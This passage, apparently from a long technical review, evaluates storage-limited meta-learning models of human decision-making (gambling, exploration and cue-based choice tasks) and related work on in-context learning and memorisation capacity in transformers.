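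That explanation depends on the games the networks trained on. Meta-learning needs many tasks, so Binz and Schulz generated a family of similar ones. They drew each deck's gain and average penalty independently at random from 0 to 150. In these games, a deck that gives 50 points more per card is 50 points better on average, so looking only at gains is a good simple rule. In the Iowa task, the decks with larger gains have much larger penalties, so this rule picks the worse decks. If the training games had paired large gains with large penalties, as casinos and risky investments often do, training would not have taught a small network to favor large gains. The below-chance result therefore depends on both the budget and an assumption about the gambles people have encountered.

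Neurologists have a different explanation for the patients' choices. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* explains that the large losses in one of the original task's bad decks come late. The player first learns that the deck is good and then has to unlearn it, which psychologists call reversal learning. In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) found that a deficit in reversal learning seemed to explain most of the ventromedial patients' trouble with the task. Fellows's 2007 review, *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, reports that patients do as well as healthy people when the task doesn't require a reversal.

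This is a problem for the storage account. Binz and Schulz shuffled the cards within each block of ten, and the small networks still preferred the high-risk decks. The networks do badly because the penalties are irregular, not because they come late, so they should still do badly in a version without the reversal, where the patients do well. Simulating that version would test this prediction directly.

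The reversal account has problems too. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* describes a later group of patients, most of whom handled reversals normally. Two completed only one reversal each, and the rest averaged 4.7.

Damage to this region also doesn't seem to cause a general loss of memory. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1998), in *Dissociation Of Working Memory from Decision Making within the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, found that four patients with damage towards the front of the region did badly at gambling but normally on a test of short-term memory. Patients with damage higher up on the right side showed the opposite pattern. The model can accommodate this because its budget applies to the learning procedure, not to running memory.

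The storage account has more difficulty explaining patients who do better than healthy people. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* describes patients with ventromedial damage whose bets were less biased than those of healthy people. Reducing the storage budget can't improve a learner's average results over the family of tasks it trained on, so the account would have to treat this betting game as unrepresentative of that family.

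### Exploration during adolescence

Binz and Schulz's other comparison used age. In the horizon task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, the experimenter tells the player which of two machines to choose in each of the first four rounds of a game. The player then has either one free choice or six. A player with only one choice can't use what it reveals, so anyone who explores more with six choices than with one is exploring strategically.

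The instructed rounds separate the two kinds of exploration. In some games the player sees one machine once and the other three times, and choosing the less familiar one counts as directed exploration. In the others the player sees each machine twice, and choosing the one with the lower average counts as random exploration.

The data came from a study of people aged 12 to 28 by Somerville, Sasse and colleagues, *Charting the expansion of strategic exploratory behavior during adolescence*. Binz and Schulz report 147 participants, two fewer than the original abstract. Strategic directed exploration increased with age, while strategic random exploration stayed the same. In networks trained with storage budgets from 100 to 10,000 nats, strategic directed exploration likewise increased with the budget (p < 0.001), and the budget had no detectable effect on strategic random exploration (p = 0.89).

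It is harder to predict that one kind of exploration changes and the other doesn't than to predict that older people do better. But the networks used little strategic random exploration at any budget, so the budget had little to change. The length of the game explained about 20% of the variation in their directed exploration and only 3% in their random exploration.

The budget's effect on directed exploration was also only about half the size of the effect of age. Binz and Schulz suspected that people expect noisier payouts than the task has. When they retrained the networks with 50% more noise, the budget's effect increased but the gap didn't close, and they conclude that other, unknown factors contribute to the change in adolescence. People also explored randomly more often than the networks did, which Binz and Schulz suggest fixing by adding a rate of completely random choices.

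That rate may change with age. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* distinguishes value-based random choices from those that ignore everything the player has learned, and finds that the latter become less common in late adolescence. If so, part of development would change the error rate ε and not the budget. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* attributes older adults' reduced random exploration to the threshold at which they commit to a choice. Age changes several things at once, so storage is only one possible explanation for age differences in exploration.

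### What larger datasets show

*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports a newer study of the horizon task, in which 82 adults chose the machine with the lower average 29% of the time when they had one choice left and 36% when they had six. Their choices of the less familiar machine rose only from 51% to 55%, which was not statistically significant. The game's length therefore affected these adults' random exploration more than their directed exploration, the opposite of its effect on the networks.

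Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled horizon-task data from 1,392 people, including the participants of Somerville and colleagues. Both kinds of exploration increased with the number of choices left, with similarly strong statistical evidence. Luo and colleagues then asked whether the extra randomness in longer games was real or a pattern too complicated for the usual three-parameter model to capture. To find out, they trained several types of neural network to predict people's choices, whereas Binz and Schulz trained theirs only to earn points.

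The networks predicted people's choices much better than the standard model did. On a scale where 0 means no better than a constant guess, the standard model scored 0.22 and the networks scored between 0.31 and 0.39. A recurrent network with only two units had the lowest of these network scores, so even a very small model could capture much of the structure in people's choices that the standard model missed. But every network predicted the first free choice less accurately in long games, where six choices remained, than in short ones. When given each person's identity as an input, the networks were right 82% of the time in short games and 76% in long ones. This gap was already present in people's first game.

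Luo and colleagues conclude that the extra variability is consistent with real randomness, but allow that unmeasured factors such as gaze or boredom could explain some of it. This makes the weak random exploration of Binz and Schulz's networks a more serious shortcoming for the storage account, because random exploration is one of the most reliable features of human behaviour in this task. Judging how well a model fits also requires knowing how predictable people are, and networks trained directly on human choices provide a useful benchmark by estimating this. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) takes the same approach with language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on records of human choices, and includes the horizon task among its tests.

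### Other limits that lead to similar choices

The exploration results so far come from Binz and his collaborators. Their *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) summarises the results as evidence that human exploration follows resource-rational principles. Even if the networks fitted people's behaviour perfectly, that would not show that the scarce resource is storage.

*Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) models a different limit. Participants chose among three fictitious airlines on a series of routes and saw whether each flight was on time. An airline's punctuality varied from route to route around its own general level, so experience on one route was useful on the next. Participants did use it, starting later routes with better airlines.

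An ideal traveller would plan with every possible value of each airline's general level, weighted by its probability. Khosravi and colleagues' limited traveller draws only a few possible values and plans as if those were the only ones. The version with a single draw fitted people better than either the ideal traveller or one who starts from scratch on every route, and the fit got worse as the number of draws increased.

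A traveller who acts on a single draw behaves much like a Thompson sampler. Binz and Schulz's networks also move towards Thompson sampling once they have a few hundred nats of storage. So a person who makes Thompson-like choices might lack the storage for a better strategy, or might have a better strategy available but consider only one possibility at a time to save effort. A bandit task alone does little to distinguish these explanations. Adding time pressure might help, since it should reduce the number of possibilities a person considers without changing a stored procedure.

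Short-term memory may also limit human exploration. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes meta-learned agents that explore even though their training never rewards exploration, but only if they have enough memory. Binz and Schulz gave all their networks the same running memory, so fitting their model to a person who forgets earlier payouts could wrongly suggest a small budget. They name short-term memory and computing time as limits that a fuller model should include.

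Binz and Schulz fitted a budget to each bandit player, but could not check whether a person's budget carries over to other tasks, because different people took part in the horizon and gambling studies. If the same people did all three tasks, those with small budgets in the bandit should show little directed exploration in the horizon task and prefer the high-risk decks in the gambling task. If the ranking of people changed from task to task, the fitted budget would describe how someone plays one game rather than measure what they can store.

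## Storage limits and simple decision rules

In the bandit and gambling tasks, people had to try an option to learn anything about it. Someone choosing between two films with the ratings, awards and directors in view already has the information and only has to combine it. Psychologists call this kind of choice a paired comparison.

Research on the task focuses on the two rules from the film example, relying on the best cue and weighting all cues equally. The best-known version of the single-cue rule is take-the-best, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996 for cues with yes-or-no values. The person checks the cues in order of validity, which is how often a cue points to the right option when the options differ on it, and chooses the option favoured by the first cue on which they differ. If the cues are numbers, such as average ratings, ties are rare, so the most valid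 cue almost always determines the choice.

### Why ignoring cues can be sensible

Ignoring cues often reduces accuracy only slightly. Binz and colleagues cite a 1999 comparison on 20 real-world problems, in which take-the-best was as accurate on average as logistic regression, which fits a separate weight to each cue. When later researchers scored only predictions for new cases, take-the-best beat every competitor.

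Simple decision rules work well partly because of the structure of the problems. If four yes-or-no cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones, so take-the-best makes the same choices as the full weighted sum. Scarce data also favor simple rules, because a learner with only a few examples can estimate one number more reliably than four. Hogarth and Karelaia found that relying on the best cue works well when validities differ widely, and that equal weighting works well when they are similar.

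These results don't explain how a person comes to have the right rule for a problem. Gigerenzer and others describe the mind as holding a toolbox of heuristics. Newell and colleagues objected in 2003 that unless the theory predicts which heuristic people will use, researchers can pick one afterwards to match the data, which makes the theory almost impossible to refute.

The experimental evidence was also mixed. Most support for take-the-best came from studies that made cues harder to get, for example by charging for each one or making people recall them from memory. Bröder and Schiffer classified 72% of people as take-the-best users under a heavy memory load and 56% without one. When all the cues were visible and free, most studies found that people combined them. Researchers also disagreed about a single task, in which people predict the weather from tarot cards. One group classified 85%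 of people as users of a simple rule, and another classified 86% as combining all the cards.

### How the bounded network decides

Binz and colleagues did not build either rule into their recurrent network with a KL penalty, a model they call bounded meta-learned inference.

After each round, the network produces a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of the four cue parameters. A fixed formula turns these eight numbers into a prediction for the next pair:

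P(A wins) = Φ( Σ μᵢxᵢ / √(2σ² + Σ sᵢ²xᵢ²) )

Here xᵢ is the difference between A and B on cue i, σ is the noise in each option's score, and Φ is the same function as in the bandit regression. Suppose A is one unit better on the first cue, B is one unit better on the second and third, the fourth is a tie, and 2σ² is 1. If the network has no uncertainty about the cue parameters, the single-cue rule (1, 0, 0, 0) gives A an 84% chance and equal weighting (1, 1, 1, 1) gives A 16%. With a standard deviation of 1 on every cue parameter, the same means give 69% and 31%.

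The penalty applies to the network's roughly 52,000 parameters, not to these eight numbers, so the objective does not directly reward a network for ignoring a cue.

The loss in this objective is the total over a ten-round task, averaged across tasks. A network that always guesses has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per round and 6.9 nats per task. At β = 0.01, the value used in the simulations, even perfect prediction improves the objective only if it adds less than 693 nats to the KL of a guessing network.

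β can also stand for experience, as it did in the bandit models. Because the loss here is an average over tasks, a limited network is as cautious as an ordinary Bayesian learner who has met only 1/β tasks, which is 100 at β = 0.01.

Binz and colleagues started each limited network from one they had trained without a penalty, then raised β gradually over the first half of a million training steps. Hinton and van Camp had also needed to introduce the penalty slowly.

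### When the simple rules appear

The simulated tasks had four cues and ten rounds. For each task, Binz and colleagues drew the cue parameters from a standard normal distribution and allowed the cues to overlap in what they revealed. They set the noise so that the ideal observer would be right 85% of the time in the tenth round. They then trained separate networks on three families of tasks:

- **Known ranking.** The cues appear in order of importance, but the learner doesn't know whether a high value helps or hurts.
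- **Known directions.** A high value always helps, but the learner doesn't know which cues matter most.
- **Neither.** The learner has only the feedback from each round.

They used the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, to see which rule a network had adopted. Applied to the sizes of the cue parameters, the coefficient is zero if all cues count equally. With four cues, its maximum is 0.75, when one cue has all the influence.

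| Sizes of the four cue parameters | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (equal weighting) | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.25 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.38 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (single cue) | 0.75 |

When the ranking of the cues was known, the limited network's coefficients were close to the maximum, so it had found the single-cue rule. When the cues' directions were known, the coefficients were close to zero, so it weighted the cues equally. When neither was known, the coefficients covered the whole range, and the network combined cues in different proportions from task to task. Binz and colleagues also compared the network's predictions with those of each rule and found that they were much closer to the single-cue rule in the ranking family, much closer to equal weighting in the directions family, and about equally far from both in the third.

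The control networks with no penalty leaned towards the matching rule only in the first rounds, so Binz and colleagues think adapting to the environment is not enough without a limit on resources.

When four cue parameters are drawn from a standard normal distribution and sorted by absolute value, those values average 1.46, 0.91, 0.55 and 0.26. If the learner knows only the ranking, its best starting estimate of every parameter is zero, since each could be positive or negative, and the direction of the top-ranked cue is by far the most useful thing to learn. If it knows only the directions, all four parameters have the same expected value, 0.80, so equal weighting is the best rule before any feedback. If it knows neither, every estimate starts at zero and no cue stands out, so no simple rule is available.

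On this reading, the family of tasks gives the network a starting rule, and the storage limit stops it from learning much beyond that rule. But other obstacles to learning from ten rounds could have the same effect. Someone who forgets the early rounds or stops paying attention should also stay close to the starting rule.

### Three experiments with aliens

Binz and colleagues then had students at Marburg predict the winners of alien sports competitions from numerical attributes with no obvious meaning. Each student played 30 tasks of ten rounds, saw the right answer after every choice, and had a chance to win a €10 voucher for scoring above a threshold. With yes-or-no cues instead of numerical ones, telling the single-cue rule from the ideal observer would have taken about four times as many tasks.

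In one study the attributes appeared in order of importance, and in another the students knew that higher values always helped. In a third, students knew neither the order of importance nor the direction of the effects, and saw only two attributes per alien. Binz and colleagues first ran that study with four attributes and report the results in an appendix.

| Information given | Cues | Students | Correct choices | Best-fitting model |
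|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 4 | 28 | 68% | Single cue for 23 |
| Directions | 4 | 24 | 74% | Equal weighting for 24 |
| Neither | 2 | 27 | 72% | Bounded network for 22 |
| Neither (original version) | 4 | 23 | 57% | Bounded network for 9 |

Binz and colleagues left the bounded network out when they classified individuals in the ranking and directions studies, because its predictions overlapped with those of the rules. They compared the ideal observer, the two rules, guessing, a model that switched between strategies, and a simple network that learned during the task. The evidence decisively favored equal weighting for every student in the directions study and the single-cue rule for 19 of the 23 students in the ranking study.

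The bounded network explained the pooled choices better than any other model when it was put back in the comparison. In the ranking study, it fit better than the single-cue rule for 12 students, whose fitted β was lower than the others'. These students behaved as if they had more storage and used more than one cue. In the directions study, the bounded network fit better than equal weighting for all but four students, and its advantage came almost entirely from the first round. Students who knew that high values helped did well from the start, while the equal-weighting model had to learn from feedback whether a high total was good or bad.

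The fit to these two groups is the best evidence that simple rules appear in the conditions the model predicts. Some independent support comes from earlier work by Newell and colleagues, who found in 2009 that people switched to equal weighting when they learned the directions of cues.

Binz and colleagues suggest that the students found directions easier to use than rankings. But directions are also more useful, because a student who knows them can add up the cues in the first round, while one who knows only the ranking has to guess.

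### Response times and the fitted penalty

In all three main studies, students with a higher fitted β tended to choose faster. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.42 in the ranking study, meaning that the student with the higher β was quicker in roughly seven out of ten pairs. It was −0.36 in the directions study. For the two-cue study, Binz and colleagues print τ as +0.37, but a minus sign is almost certainly missing. They report a z-score of −2.54, which must have the same sign as τ, and they describe the same relationship as in the other studies.

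This is encouraging because Binz and colleagues estimated β from choices alone, without using response times. But a strategy with a short description can still be slow, since the KL penalty doesn't count computation. More simply, the correlation may reflect effort as much as storage. β was the only number the researchers fitted for the bounded network, whereas the ideal observer and the two rules each had an adjustable noise level. If a student clicked quickly and carelessly, their choices would look random, and the bounded network could match them only with a high β. Fitting a rate of random choices alongside β, as Binz and Schulz did for the bandit, would help separate effort from storage.

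### Weaknesses in the design

The ideal observer did not know the ranking or the directions. Its starting estimates were the same in every study, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this makes it less than ideal. This put it at a disadvantage against students in the first two studies, so its poor fit there is weak evidence of whether they lacked storage. The unlimited network is a fairer comparison because it had trained on tasks with the same information. Binz and colleagues included it among the seven settings of β, from 0 to 0.1, that they tried for each student, but they don't report how many students it fitted best.

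The two-cue study avoids this problem, since nobody in it had extra information. The bounded network beat the ideal observer there, and to find out why, Binz and colleagues looked at the students' answers to questions asked after each task. The network matched their judgements about the directions of the cues far better, by a Bayes factor of 1.4 × 10²⁴. Each of the 27 students gave 60 such judgements, so the network had a small but consistent advantage, on average giving each judgement about 3.5% more probability. The ideal observer did very slightly better on judgements about which cue mattered more.

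The original four-cue study is harder to explain. Only 14 of the 23 students did better than chance, and their choices did not improve from the first round to the tenth. Binz and colleagues call the students' limited cognitive resources "a dominating factor" in this result. But at β = 0.01, the simulated networks handled the same tasks by combining cues. Students who were near chance with four unknown cues would need a much higher β, yet students from the same university managed the four-cue tasks in the other studies.

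People may be limited by running memory instead. To learn four directions at once, a person has to keep track of ten rounds of numbers, and the penalty doesn't limit the network's running memory. The earlier finding that memory load pushed people towards take-the-best also supports this explanation. Binz and colleagues expect that people could learn the four-cue version with more rounds per task, and extra rounds would help someone who learns slowly. They chose two cues for the replacement study only after getting the four-cue results, so the model's success there is weaker evidence than if two cues had been the original plan.

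The results over repeated tasks favour a storage limit over inexperience as the explanation. If a student behaved like a network with β = 0.03 only because they had met about 33 similar tasks, another 30 should have nearly doubled their experience. But accuracy didn't improve reliably over the 30 tasks in any of the studies, and in the three main studies the best-fitting strategies stayed the same throughout.

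The students also adapted to the information as soon as they received it. The model doesn't explain this, because Binz and colleagues trained a separate network for each family of tasks. A person who can use a single cue, add up cues or combine them as the instructions require has to store all three procedures and a way to choose between them. The penalty for one network doesn't include all of that storage. Binz and colleagues suggest that a single network could take a description of the environment as an input, which would let a modeller count the total storage.

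### Which tasks to train on

A modeller who calls a network optimal has to say for which tasks. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, which Binz cites, no learning algorithm does better than another on average across all possible problems. The simulations above used the same random generator as the experiments, so the networks' training matched the alien competitions exactly, whereas the students presumably learned about cues from films, food and people.

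Szollosi and Newell have criticised rational models because the researcher works out in advance how to represent the environment, which is the hard part for a real learner. Binz and colleagues replied that their method needs only examples of tasks, so a modeller could train it on real decisions.

Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*. They asked Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, to name everyday quantities that predict one another, such as study time and test scores, and then to list plausible values for them. For paired comparison, they generated about 7,000 tasks for each of the three kinds of information and trained a transformer on them with no storage penalty. They call the result ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI).

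Jagadish and colleagues ran ERMI on tasks from the generator used in the alien studies and measured the Gini coefficient in the tenth round. It averaged 0.34 when the ranking was known, 0.07 when the directions were known and 0.18 when neither was. They interpret these values as the single-cue rule, equal weighting and a weighted combination, respectively. They conclude that adaptation to natural tasks is enough to explain much of human learning and decision-making, which seems to contradict the 2022 conclusion that adaptation was not enough.

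However, a coefficient of 0.34 is well below the maximum of 0.75 that a single-cue rule would produce, and close to the average of about 0.3 for four numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. It corresponds to cue parameters such as 9, 4, 2 and 2, where the best cue has about half of the total influence. ERMI gives the best cue roughly the prominence it has in the task and still uses the others. The three averages fall in the same order as in the 2022 simulations, but only the limited network of 2022 relied almost entirely on one cue.

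The generated tasks may be partly responsible. When Jagadish and colleagues asked for cues in order of importance, the first cue was the most predictive in 52% of tasks, compared with 44% when they did not ask. Training on such unreliable rankings probably makes a network less likely to rely on the first cue alone. Asking for positive cues worked better, raising the proportion of cues with a positive relationship from 79% to 92%. The 79% fits Binz and colleagues' guess that people find directions easy because positive relationships are common in the world.

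Jagadish and colleagues also fitted ERMI to the students who had neither kind of information. They estimated that it was the best model for 73% of the population in the two-cue study and 63% in the four-cue study. The other models included an unlimited network trained on the generator that had produced the students' tasks. Changing only the training tasks therefore improved the fit to people without limiting storage. But the comparison did not include the bounded network or the ranking and directions studies, where students had used the simplest rules.

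### Adding the limit back

Evidence from category learning also shows how much the choice of tasks matters. In an experiment by Shepard and colleagues, people learn to sort eight shapes into two groups according to six types of rule. In type 1 a single feature, such as colour, decides the group. Type 2 combines two features, types 3 to 5 have a rule with exceptions, and type 6 requires people to memorise every shape. Jagadish and colleagues compared the average error rates of people, ERMI and an unlimited network trained on hand-made tasks in which a weighted sum of the features separates the groups.

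| Type | People | ERMI | Network trained on hand-made tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 8.9% | 40.9% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 11.2% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 12.1% | 8.9% | 28.8% |
| 6 | 20.5% | 11.7% | 42.0% |

Training on natural tasks brought the network much closer to people, but ERMI did not reproduce the full pattern. People made about ten times as many errors on type 6 as on type 1, while ERMI made only twice as many. Jagadish and colleagues describe ERMI's order of difficulty as matching people's, but in these averages type 2 was slightly harder for ERMI than types 3 and 4. An ERMI with limited storage might make relatively more errors on the complicated rules, as people do.

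Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference Explains Human Category Learning*, built a model called BERMI by training a network with limited computational capacity on tasks generated by a language model. They took the idea from Simon, who compared the structure of a task and the abilities of the person doing it to the two blades of a pair of scissors. In two category-learning experiments, BERMI predicted people's choices better than eight other models, and it was much better at capturing how difficult people found the tasks and how quickly they learned them.

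BERMI's results have appeared only as a one-page abstract, with no figures and no list of the eight models it was compared with. Jagadish et al. reported in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) that ERMI had beaten seven other models in two experiments. If ERMI is among BERMI's eight competitors, the storage limit improved the fit, but by an unknown amount. Jagadish's CV lists a larger BERMI study, covering function learning, decision-making and category learning, as in preparation.

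The alien studies offer a sharper test of what the limit adds to paired comparison. In the ranking study, a single-cue strategy best described 23 of 28 students, while ERMI uses several cues even when it has the ranking. If the limit matters, BERMI should fit those students better than ERMI. The training tasks would need reliable rankings, because otherwise a poor fit by ERMI could come from the tasks rather than the missing limit.

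A better fit for BERMI would support a storage limit, but an equal fit would not rule one out. Jagadish and colleagues point out in the ERMI paper that language models learn from text written by people with limited resources. The generated tasks may therefore already reflect human limits, and a network trained on them could inherit simple habits without a penalty of its own.

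## Networks trained without an explicit penalty

The limited networks described so far traded fit against complexity because their training objective included a KL term. Ordinary networks have no such term. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked whether ordinary transformers also make a similar trade, and found a short formula that closely predicts their behaviour.

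### Memorising and generalising predictors

The networks were small transformers trained on sequences that each came from one of D tasks, with D between 4 and 4,096. Nothing in a sequence names its task, so the network has to infer the task from earlier items to predict the next one. Its parameters stay fixed while it processes a sequence, as in the meta-learned bandit networks. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of inference in-context learning.

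Wurgaft and colleagues compared the transformers with two Bayesian learners. The memorising predictor's prior contains only the D training tasks, while the generalising predictor's prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from.

| Setting | What the network sees | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | Draws from one urn with 8 to 16 kinds of ball | Works out which training urns fit the draws and averages their proportions | Counts the draws of each kind and adds one to each count |
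| Linear regression | Inputs paired with noisy outputs | Averages the coefficients of the training tasks, favouring those that fit | Estimates the coefficients afresh, with a pull towards zero |
| Classification | Noisy items with labels, then one of them again without its label | Recalls the item's label from training | Copies the label of the most similar item in the sequence |

Suppose the balls are all red or blue, and the two training urns are 90% and 20% red. After red, red, blue, the memorising predictor gives the first urn a probability of 0.72 and puts the chance of another red at 70%. The generalising predictor computes (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%. If a new urn yields 50 reds in 100 draws, the generalising predictor puts the chance of another red at 50%, while the memorising predictor gives the 20% urn a probability close to 1 and so puts the chance at about 20%.

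The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, and training minimises only that loss. Yet the transformers resembled the memorising predictor throughout training only when D was small. When D was large, they resembled the generalising predictor. At intermediate values of D, they resembled the generalising predictor first and moved towards the memorising one as training went on.

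### The odds formula

To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues treat the transformer as a mixture of the two predictors. After N training steps, the log odds of the memorising predictor (M) against the generalising one (G) are

η = g · N^(1−a) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^b − K_G^b)

and M's share of the mixture is 1/(1 + e^(−η)). The paper writes b as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight.

In the loss term, ΔL is how much lower M's average loss is on the training tasks. An ideal Bayesian learner would gather evidence in proportion to N. Networks learn more slowly as training continues, so the formula uses N^(1−a), with a between 0 and 1.

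In the complexity term, K is a predictor's Kolmogorov complexity. To estimate it, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor in Python, bundled it with any data it needs, compressed the bundle with four standard programs and kept the smallest result. G's program is the same for any number of tasks, but M's needs a table of the training tasks that grows with D.

They fitted a, b and g to the transformers' predictions, and all three were necessary. Without b, for example, the formula penalised complexity much more than the transformers did. When the exponent b is below 1, each further bit counts for less. With b = 0.5, a program of 10,000 bits counts as 100, and one of 40,000 bits as 200.

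The formula has the same structure as the KL objective. Let q be a distribution over two options, M and G, and let the prior give each a probability proportional to 2^(−K^b). The q that minimises expected loss plus KL then has exactly the odds in the formula. Counting N steps as g · N^(1−a) is equivalent to using a penalty weight of N^a/g, so the transformers behave as if the penalty weight rose during training.

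### Predictions and fit

Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the formula favours G. If training continues, the loss term overtakes it and M takes over. A larger D makes M's table longer. It also reduces ΔL, because when there are many training tasks the two predictors give similar answers. Setting η to zero gives the number of steps before the switch:

N* = [ ln 2 · (K_M^b − K_G^b) / (g · ΔL) ]^(1/(1−a))

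If a is 0.5, the outer exponent is 2, so doubling the quantity in brackets quadruples the delay. The delay should therefore grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. If ΔL is close enough to zero, the switch may never happen, however long training lasts.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 combinations of setting and network design, with 11 training runs each. They fitted the three numbers on 80% of the conditions and used the rest to check the fit.

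| Setting | Match to the transformers' predictions | Correlation between M's predicted share and the transformers' position between G and M |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.97 (R²) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

The last column is the harder test because the formula was never fitted to the transformers' position between M and G. A close match to the transformer is easier to get, since any mixture of M and G matches it well when the two agree.

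The delay in the urn setting did grow faster than D. Runs with fewer tasks lasted 100,000 steps, but training was extended to 2 million steps with 256 tasks and 10 million with 512 to see the switch. In the two longest runs, the switch came later than the formula predicted.

Networks with wider feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, memorised more. The formula accounts for this through b, which fell roughly exponentially as width increased.

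### What the fitted price measures

The results support the idea that a network can behave like a learner with a complexity penalty even when its training includes no explicit one. But this evidence for a limit is weaker than evidence from a network trained under a storage budget, where the modeller sets the limit before observing the behaviour, because Wurgaft and colleagues choose the b that fits the behaviour they have already observed.

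The length of a Python program can be a poor guide to how complex it is for a transformer. In classification with 16-dimensional items and few tasks, the memorising and generalising programs compressed to about the same size, but the transformers clearly tended to memorise. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising program by five in those conditions to get a good fit.

The transformers also tended to stop short of the memorising predictor, although according to the formula they should eventually reach it. Gradually lowering the learning rate (the size of the training steps) helped, but not reliably. In linear regression, it worked when training began with 500 warm-up steps but failed with 5,000.

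The apparent penalty on memorising may reflect the time it takes instead of the storage it uses. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, showing them half of all possible problems. For the prime 113, memorising the 6,328 training answers takes about 43,000 bits, which they estimate these networks need about 55,000 parameters to store. Small networks with enough room to memorise still learned the general rule straight away. Memorisation came first only in larger networks, starting near the size at which they could memorise random answers faster than they could learn division.

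Memorisation time depended on how much of the network's capacity the data filled. Song and Ye's fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data when they fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. A network can therefore end up with a simple solution because the complicated one takes longer to learn, even when it has spare capacity. This could also explain the smaller b in wider networks, since larger networks memorise the same data faster.

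### How many bits a network can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of networks directly in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained transformers on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no string helps to predict another. If a coder could compress a training string to 500 bits using the trained network's probabilities, the parameters must hold the other 204. The total stored across all strings rises as the training set grows, then levels off at the network's capacity.

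Networks trained with 16-bit numbers could store an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, and those trained with 32-bit numbers could store 3.83. Doubling the file size therefore increased capacity by only 9%.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used the same method on adapters, which are small sets of new parameters trained on top of a frozen network. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports earlier estimates by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained transformers on synthetic facts.

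| Study | What the network memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, training from scratch | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, retraining a whole network | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, training only an adapter | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
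| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, but Song and Ye's networks fall well below it. Training time explains part of the spread, as the two rows for synthetic facts show. Storage also depends on where the parameters are in the network. Adapters of about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the feed-forward layers and 2.03 in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions. All these figures are lower limits on capacity, because a better training method might store more.

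These measurements estimate how much information a network can hold about its data, which is close to the largest possible mutual information between data and parameters. They are not KL divergences from a prior, but the average KL penalty can't be smaller than the mutual information. Networks that memorize random strings must therefore have a large average KL under any proper prior.

For a network that learns an ordinary task, capacity is a poor guide to KL. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions. They measured how much better the adapter compressed the answers it had trained on than comparable unseen answers, and subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other additions. The adapter held about 193 bits specific to its examples, though it had room for 4.4 million at 2 bits per parameter. The 193 bits exclude anything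 it stored about addition in general, which a KL penalty would include.

At 3.5 bits per parameter, the 49,152 recurrent connections in Binz and Schulz's network could hold about 120,000 nats, twelve times their largest budget. The comparison is rough, because their network is not a transformer and their prior does not fix the zero point of the scale. Still, their budgets probably limited the networks far more than the number of parameters did.

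### Measuring description length after training

A closer counterpart to the KL penalty is the probability of finding the trained network by chance. Let the prior p be the distribution from which training draws its starting parameters, and let A be the region of parameter values that behave almost like the trained network. If q is p restricted to A, then q(θ)/p(θ) equals 1/p(A) everywhere in A, so

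KL(q‖p) = −ln p(A)

*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same definition of information content for the region of parameters that solve the task. It also notes that a sender could transmit a solution using a method similar to minimal random coding.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated p(A) by moving away from the trained parameters in random directions until the network's outputs had changed by 0.01 nats of KL on average. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimate of p(A) was one in 10 to the power of 360 million. This corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter.

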